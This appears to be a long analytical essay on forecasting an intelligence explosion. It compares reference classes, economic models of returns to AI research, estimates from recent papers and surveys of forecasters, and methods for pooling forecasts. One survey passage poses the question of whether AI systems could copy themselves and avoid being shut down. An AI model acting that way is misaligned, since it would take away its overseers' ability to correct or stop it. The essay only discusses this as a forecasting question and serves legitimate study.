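In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to reduce the dispute to a single quantity. He introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, and after each step the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. Before the final pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would not level off. It then doubled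 every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

Someone who used the earlier pulls of the control rod as a reference class would have predicted another levelling-off. Fermi knew the reaction would keep growing because he understood the neutron physics. He also knew his margin before it ran away. The reactor's k, the neutron multiplication factor, was 1.0006 with the small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay, and 0.9946 without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

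For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting one improvement. If the return is too low, progress fizzles out. If it is about one, growth stays roughly exponential, which is the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If it is well above one, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

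Yudkowsky's evidence for a high return comes from human evolution. *Homo erectus* had roughly twice the brain volume of *Australopithecus*, and modern humans have about three times the volume of *Australopithecus*. The second step didn't take ten times as long as the first, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". What is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. Our ancestors are also a biased sample, because if their brains had stopped growing, we would not be able to study the question.

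Chess programs suggest the opposite. Multiplying the computing power of a fixed program by a given factor lets it look only a set number of moves further ahead and raises its rating by a roughly constant amount. But chess software has recently improved much faster than the hardware. So even Yudkowsky's causal argument relies on evidence from past cases, and apes and chess programs suggest different answers.

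### The return on research

Economists have since defined a version of this quantity that they can try to measure, called r, the return on research effort. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. Efficiency here means how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing.

Suppose that AI systems have taken over all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. The usual model is

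dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the efficiency of the software, R is the amount of research under way and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The return r is λ/β. Since R now rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or r is greater than 1. This is the same accelerating equation that Roodman fitted to world product, with B equal to λ − β.

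The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months (an invented figure).

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 months | 10.6 months | 21.5 months | 10.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 1.6 months | 9 days | 1.7 years |

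Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it need not follow if the return is too low or if something else limits research. This approach also partly meets Hanson's demand for tested terms, because economists first used the model on ordinary industries such as farming and semiconductors, where they found that steady progress takes ever more researchers.

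### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The values of r in the table span recent estimates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after machines took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes more cautiously that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

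All of this assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI companies also use large amounts of computing to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If they can do so easily, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If they can't, a fixed supply of computing limits research however many machine researchers there are. Each improvement would then have to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell from their data which case holds. Chan and colleagues think much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

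Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. The first is the return on research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, about 6.5, is the number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive than its predecessor did.

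Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9% for each point on the index. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough".

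Their conclusion also depends on the first number. They list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. The table shows their calculation repeated with each estimate, assuming each time that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Loop strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | If 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
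| 3.5-fold | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With the highest estimate and the engineers' own figure, the loop is already strong enough, but that combination is unlikely because it uses the most generous value for both. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the gains may have come late. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so their result describes the recent past better than the next few years.

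### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish figures that sound more dramatic. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code. OpenAI says the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months.

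These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but the condition depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work without using any of people's time, and people move to the other 74%. If research needs every task in the same proportion as before, it speeds up by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. A fourfold gain would require AI to take over 75% of the work. AI also helps people with work they still lead, so the true gain is probably larger than 1.35, but the comparison is another reason to doubt the engineers' fourfold figure.

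Rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is self-sustaining either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining, and a loop can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible. The model also allows for an alternative to Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would take off alone. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can sustain an acceleration that no single company could.

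An acceleration may also be brief or narrow. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computing, but improving that process further saves little until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. They also think AI may get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, without getting much better at the wider range of work that an economic Singularity would require.

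### Past data inside the causal models

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the simple model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli's version sets two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. Its efficiency must also grow fast enough, or a fixed supply of chips will be spread ever more thinly over the tasks it has taken over. Each condition has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1.

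The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them met both conditions for an explosion. That share depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

A forecaster using this model still has to choose among past cases, because each input is estimated from past data. The task return uses METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. Using the 196-day figure for models since 2019 instead lowers the return from 3.45 to about 2.3, which still meets the condition. The choice of efficiency data matters much more. Tadepalli's preferred measure, the falling cost of reaching a given score on a science test, gives a return of 1.36 by itself. Averaging it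 with three estimates based on the cost of training models lowers the return to 1.07. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli also compares published estimates of the return on software research, and they vary with the field that supplied the data:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
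| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

A forecaster who uses chess as the comparison expects progress to slow after machines take over the research, while one who uses language models expects it to accelerate. Language models are the better choice, since companies now use them to do AI research, and their range is the only one entirely above 1. But that range comes from one short period in a single young field.

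The Lucas critique applies to these numbers too. Researchers estimated r from years when people did nearly all the research, but the models apply it to a time when machines do. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect their measure of the return, which assumes steady growth, to hold if an acceleration begins. If machines are better researchers than people, the old estimate may be too low.

The historical return may also be too high. The computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while a software-only explosion would have to happen on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software has improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for large models, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the past gains may therefore have depended on the growing supply of chips. In this case the critique doesn't establish the direction of the error,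 so we can't tell from the weak inside view whether the historical return is too high or too low.

A direct measurement would depend less on history. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare how much progress they make. Since that would be expensive, they suggest varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

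## Why analysts choose different classes, and how to combine them

The table below compares the six classes. Failed prophecies and past research goals have separate rows because they lead to different forecasts.

| Class | Quantity tracked | Cases | Question | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law (Kurzweil) | Computation per dollar | 49 machines, five technologies | When | Human-level AI in 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Computation per dollar still doubling no faster than once a year in the 2030s |
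| AI capability (METR's data) | Length of task that AI models complete half the time | 26 AI systems | When | Month-long tasks between January 2027 and February 2028 | A much longer doubling time on new, longer tasks |
| Farming and industry (Hanson) | World product | Two jumps, or three with brain growth | How fast, and roughly when | Output doubling every week to month, by about 2075 | Machines doing nearly all work while growth stays ordinary |
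| Accelerating growth (Roodman) | World product | One history of 12,000 years | When | Infinite output around 2047 if the curve holds | The next doubling of output taking 20 years or more instead of 14 |
| Failed prophecies (taw) | Predictions that came true | Many, with no fixed list | Whether | Almost certainly no Singularity | One clear success |
| Research goals (Davidson) | Years or effort without success | 11 achievements in the main class | Whether, by a given date | 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036 | Ambitious goals succeeding much more often than he estimates |
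| Changes of designer (Yudkowsky) | What does the designing | Two | How large | A bigger break than farming, with no date | AI taking over AI research without speeding it up |

The dates in the table are for different events, so one can be right and another wrong. Machines could match people in 2029, and $1,000 could buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045, while world output still grew by 3% a year. Kurzweil's dates for AI and computing would be right, and Roodman's date for output would be wrong.

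Some of the forecasts conflict. taw's is incompatible with those of Kurzweil, Hanson, Roodman and Yudkowsky, though not with METR's trend. Davidson's figures also conflict with Kurzweil's date of 2029. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, Davidson's formula with one trial per year gives a 3/372, or 0.8%, chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Definitions explain part of the gap, since Davidson's AGI has to do more than pass for human in conversation. The rest arises because the yearly version of Davidson's formula ignores progress in hardware, while Kurzweil's curve ignores how often research goals fail.

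### Definitions, data and causes

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, classifies the disagreements in podcast debates about AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The first three kinds also help explain why analysts choose different reference classes.

Kurzweil plots computation because he ties the Singularity to an amount of computation, while Hanson plots output because he means a jump in economic growth. Forecasting the Singularity in Vinge's sense, a point beyond which prediction fails, would require a record of how far ahead past forecasts stayed accurate, which none of the six classes provides.

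Analysts also tend to plot what somebody has already measured. Kurzweil could look up the speeds and prices of old computers. Yudkowsky cares most about the ability of whatever does the designing, but nobody has a historical series for that. A well-measured quantity can be a poor substitute for the one of interest. Yudkowsky notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, so scientists published about 2.8 times as many in 2010 as in 1970. Yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Forecasters may therefore disagree about whether progress is exponential or has stalled, depending on whether they count papers or look at how people live.

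The third disagreement is about whether past cases need to share a cause with the new one or only an outward pattern. Yudkowsky's forum post *The Outside View's Domain* illustrates the danger of relying on outward patterns with an argument from Plato. Plato argues that opposites come from each other, as sleeping comes from waking and waking from sleeping. Since death comes from life, he concludes that life must also come from death, and that the souls of the dead must therefore exist in Hades. The examples of sleeping and waking are true, but the cause of waking is not evidence about what happens to the dead.

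Insisting on shared causes doesn't end the dispute, because people disagree about causes too. Yudkowsky admits this in his 2013 paper, but says he has some idea how to check a proposed cause against evidence, whereas he doesn't know what to do once two people have each settled on a different reference class. In his experience they end up saying, in effect, "I'm taking my reference class and going home." The recent work on returns to AI research partly supports him, because both sides now have a number they can try to estimate, though their estimates still depend on which past cases they choose.

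### Must the class be obvious in advance?

An analyst may also pick a class because it supports a conclusion he already holds. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005, three years before their longer debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might come about, when they should look at how long similar innovations took.

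Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that people tend to choose looser analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed".

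Hanson thought the requirement was too strict and proposed a class on the spot, made up of all the occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. Counting how many of those events happened and how long they took would give a useful estimate even for someone who knew nothing else about the event being forecast. A statistician could improve the estimate by adding other features of the predictions to a regression.

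Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that nobody can make up a class after formulating the question and call the result an outside view. He contrasted Hanson's proposal with Kahneman's curriculum team, for whom the obvious comparison was other curriculum teams. Hanson could have guessed what his own class would show before he suggested it. Yudkowsky wrote that he might as well have used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of cases in Hanson's class. Anyone compiling one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would more easily remember the successes or the failures depending on what he wanted to prove.

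Yudkowsky refused to list criteria for what makes a class obvious, because he thought they would only give people more points at which to argue for the answer they wanted. By his standard, an outside view is available when a forecaster can learn from a paper or an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing."

Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such restriction in their paper. They warn that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. Hanson wrote that statistical methods work on any set of cases, and that the bias comes from leaving out cases because of which way they would move the result. He argued that even a crude outside view usually improves on an inside view, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

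Hanson's evidence, like Tetlock's, comes from questions with a record of similar cases, so it only weakly supports using a crude outside view on a Singularity. But Yudkowsky's standard is unusable as a rule, because Kurzweil and Hanson each found their own class obvious. A forecaster could follow a weaker version by writing down the class, the source of the cases and the rule for including them before counting any outcomes. This would prevent the forecaster from dropping inconvenient cases later, though not from choosing a class with a predictable answer.

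The exchange is also a reason to be cautious about attributing motives. The class Hanson proposed in 2005 is close to taw's and would probably support scepticism, whereas his 1998 paper on growth modes supports a dramatic jump. He would hardly have suggested both if he had been choosing classes to favour one conclusion.

### A definition that includes a class

Sometimes the wording of a question sets the comparison before anyone chooses a reference class. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Anyone who forecasts transformative AI in this sense is already measuring its size against Hanson's two main cases.

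The definition is useful because it lets people discuss very large effects without first agreeing on what intelligence is, or whether a machine has to think like a human to cause them. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the definition leaves unclear what would count as comparable. If the measure is the growth rate of world product, the change has to be enormous, since by Hanson's figures the two revolutions sped up growth by factors of 60 to 250. If the measure is income per person, farming might not qualify, because in Kremer's model the extra food supported a larger population and left each person about as poor as before.

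Other writers have defined the term more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote one definition that requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" and another that requires only AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. They propose separating three levels of change. At the narrowest level, nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but not most of the economy. At the middle level, electricity changed nearly every industry. At the broadest level, the farming and industrial revolutions changed how almost everyone lived.

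The level of change matters because each level has its own historical record. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five waves of technology: steam power from 1770, railways and factories from 1825, electricity and steel from 1860, mass production from 1930, and computers from 1980. The average gap between their starting dates is 52.5 years, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would expect another wave to begin in the early 2030s. The larger revolutions have happened only twice in about 12,000 years. Two people could therefore give very different probabilities for "transformative AI" only because they have different sizes of change in mind. The list of five waves is also partly a matter of judgment, since historians picked them out afterwards and could have divided the same inventions differently.

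### What surveys of forecasters have measured

An analyst's profession also seems likely to influence the choice of class, since Kurzweil, an inventor, plots machines and Hanson, an economist, plots output. But there is some evidence that training doesn't determine the forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) compared forecasts for the American economy from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records and the general public. The forecasts differed much less between these groups than within them. Participants forecast growth and employment and weren't asked about reference classes, so two economists could have reached the same number by different comparisons.

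The economists also made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days. Even then, they expected growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate at which the economy doubles every 20 years. The United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War. In their overall forecasts, most economists stayed close to recent trends, citing historical base rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies among their reasons.

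Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they differ on how soon such AI would arrive. Two experts could therefore accept the same METR trend and still disagree about a Singularity in Hanson's sense.

A smaller study found a similar pattern for catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 22 participants. Half were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization), and half were concerned. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of the project's funder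 and members of the effective altruism movement.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
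| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they weren't far apart on the risk over a thousand years. They disagreed about what would happen in the decades after such AI arrived. Extrapolating trends in chips or benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

Participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an organization such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Even a question that good would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities mattered less, although people argue about them more.

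The researchers explain the gap by something close to a difference in reference class. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics distrusted.

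The researchers measured the forecasts, the hours people worked and the lack of convergence, but they inferred the two starting points from what participants said and wrote. They didn't assign the starting points, so the study can't show that these caused the forecasts. Someone who already thought the risk was high might have chosen the extinct mammals as a comparison afterwards. Because of how the project recruited people, profession, forecasting record and opinion also overlapped, and 22 participants are too few to separate their effects.

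Explanations based on motive or character are less well supported by the data. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and the researchers suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The researchers also mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation, but their summary reports no test of it.

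A reader commenting under the summary suggested that people make long theoretical arguments because of the position they are defending, not because they have a taste for theory. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past won't continue. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that people with good forecasting records had heard these arguments and hardly changed their minds.

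That reply depends on the sceptics' forecasting records carrying over to AI, and the evidence for this is mixed. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in one of its earlier studies had underestimated how fast AI would improve on several standard tests, superforecasters most of all. Expecting slow change had made their capability forecasts too low, but this doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, where there is no record to check.

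### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, when panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Each level corresponds to past innovations of a certain size, so the ratings directly measure how likely panelists find several of the comparisons in this debate.

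| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The first row is the remainder after subtracting the published figures for the higher levels. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at least as important as farming by 2040. The scale measures broad effects on society, so this is not a 35% chance that output will double every few weeks. The averages also suggest that few people on the panel can be fully confident in a single comparison.

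Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. In the 2023 project, the sceptics had barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, and had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The rise fits that claim, but we can't tell from the survey summary what changed people's minds.

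Panelists also gave dates for AGI, defined here as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050 if agreement comes this century, a condition that news reports could easily omit. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 without that condition. Experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes 60% overall, so the even-odds date falls in the late 2050s. This is rough because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians.

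The question is also about what panelists will believe, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, thanks the institute for revising its report after readers objected to how it presented another question of this type.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can already be partly checked. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model is about 4 hours.) Most of the growth that experts expected by December had therefore happened by May. Superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than experts did,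 so they were not consistently more cautious.

### Using several classes at once

In the forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests avoiding reference class tennis by using several classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything important about the case itself. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's own liking for Asian food all help to predict how good dinner will be, and most people combine such evidence without any theory. But someone who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour should expect a strange dinner regardless of the reviews. Muehlhauser also recommends saying "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view, as a reminder that there are others.

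A forecaster who wants to combine the six classes first has to turn each into a probability for the same event by the same date, such as a jump in world growth before 2100. Treating Hanson's jumps as equally likely in every doubling gives 20–25%. Roodman's equation gives nearly 100% if it stays true, and Laplace's rule applied to a hundred failed prophecies gives about 1%. METR's trend and Yudkowsky's two changes of designer don't give a probability by themselves.

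The arithmetic is easier to follow with invented numbers. Three classes give an event probabilities of 2%, 50% and 80%, and the forecaster weights them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary weighted average is

0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 36.8%, or about 37%.

Another method averages the logarithms of the odds. Odds are p/(1 − p), so the three probabilities become odds of 1/49, 1 and 4. The weighted average of their logarithms is

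0.4 × ln(1/49) + 0.4 × ln 1 + 0.2 × ln 4 = −1.56 + 0 + 0.28 = −1.28.

That corresponds to odds of 0.278, or a probability of 0.278/1.278 = 22%.

The two answers differ because pooling log odds is more sensitive to small probabilities than ordinary averaging. If the first class gave 0.2% instead of 2%, the ordinary average would fall by less than a percentage point, to 36%, but the log-odds figure would fall from 22% to 10%. If any class gives exactly zero, the log-odds figure is zero regardless of the other classes, so taw's 0% success rate is unsuitable as a direct input. A forecaster who pools log odds has to decide whether the next prophecy has an 8% or a 0.1% chance of coming true, a choice that hardly affects the ordinary average.

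The right method depends on what the weights mean. If exactly one class is the correct guide, and each weight is the chance that its class is that guide, probability theory requires the ordinary average. But perhaps none of them is, and each captures part of the truth. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post cites a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues, who found that standard Bayesian model averaging performs poorly in practice because it assumes that only one model is correct, and that allowing for mixtures of models improved it. Log odds are one way to combine partial guides, though that study doesn't show they are the best way.

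The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a finding is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, which triples the odds. The log-odds figure rises from 22% to 45%, whether the forecaster updates before or after combining the three classes. Updating the ordinary average of 37% gives 64%, but updating the classes separately and keeping the old weights gives only 51%. The 51% is wrong because the weights should change too. The finding was more probable under the class that gave 80% than under the one that gave 2%, so the 80% class should gain weight relative to the other. The correct new weights are about 0.24, 0.46 and 0.30, which again give an average of 64%.

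Neither method helps with choosing the initial weights, which matter more than the choice of method.

| Weights for 2%, 50% and 80% | Ordinary average | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 24% | 10% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 37% | 22% |
| Equal | 44% | 30% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 52% | 44% |

Analysts will usually give a large weight to a class they already found persuasive, so they will still disagree, but about weights. Hanson would favour classes whose concepts a large community of researchers has found useful, which suggests a high weight for economic growth. Muehlhauser's test is whether the past cases share a causal structure with the new one, and Yudkowsky would give growth under human researchers a low weight by that test. Assigning weights does let analysts see how much their disagreement changes the forecast. If two people's weights produce 37% and 44%, they have little reason to keep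 arguing.

Some of the classes also share data. Hanson and Roodman both rely on rough estimates of ancient population, so an error there would affect both forecasts. Suppose that the classes giving 50% and 80% in the example share data too. With equal weights for all three classes, the ordinary average is 44% and the log-odds figure is 30%. With half the weight on the 2% class and a quarter on each of the others, they fall to about a third and 17%. The trends in computing and AI capability also overlap, since better chips contribute to both. If METR's trend is already among the classes, a forecaster who uses Muehlhauser's final adjustment to raise the result for recent AI progress counts that progress twice.

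### Kokotajlo's objection to the label

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects both to choosing weights by intuition and to calling the result an "outside view". He had noticed people in his circle using the term for taking a frequency from a set of similar cases, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and reacting to how strange an idea sounded. He listed the things people called outside views and the things they called inside views, and one model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

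The experiments on planning support the first of these uses. Kokotajlo complains that people extend that method's good reputation to all the others. For instance, he thinks someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or only a feeling. He also denies that research on superforecasters supports the common habit of adding up some outside and inside views with intuitive weights. He recommends dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

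In Kokotajlo's terms, only some of the six classes are reference classes. Kurzweil, METR and Roodman extrapolate trends. Hanson's few jumps and Yudkowsky's two changes of designer are analogies, which Kokotajlo describes as reference classes held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. taw appeals to a frequency but has no dataset. Kokotajlo cites Davidson's work as an example of using a true reference class.

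Knowing which method a forecast uses makes its errors easier to find. The causes of a trend may not last, and the resemblance behind an analogy may be superficial. But a forecast isn't wrong just because it relies on a trend or an analogy. A trend with good data, such as the price of computation, can be a better guide than a frequency calculated from poorly remembered cases.

Reviewers on the forum agreed with much of Kokotajlo's criticism of the term "outside view", but not all of them accepted his solution. One argued that people misuse plenty of good words, and that it would be enough to ask a speaker which meaning he intended. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer agreed that the term made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms.

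Yudkowsky's 2013 paper proposes using the historical records to eliminate theories, which avoids having to decide which record AI resembles most. Chess programs, chipmaking, human evolution and world output followed different curves, and he argues that we shouldn't treat them as rival evidence for a single law of growth. A good causal model of how effort turns into progress should be consistent with all of them, and getting any one of these histories wrong counts against the model.

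Forecasters have begun to build models that use trends as inputs in this way. AI Futures, a group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's time horizons in its original model to help estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than give up AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. A forecaster who builds such a model no longer has to choose a single class for the whole Singularity, but still has to choose past cases to estimate each part.
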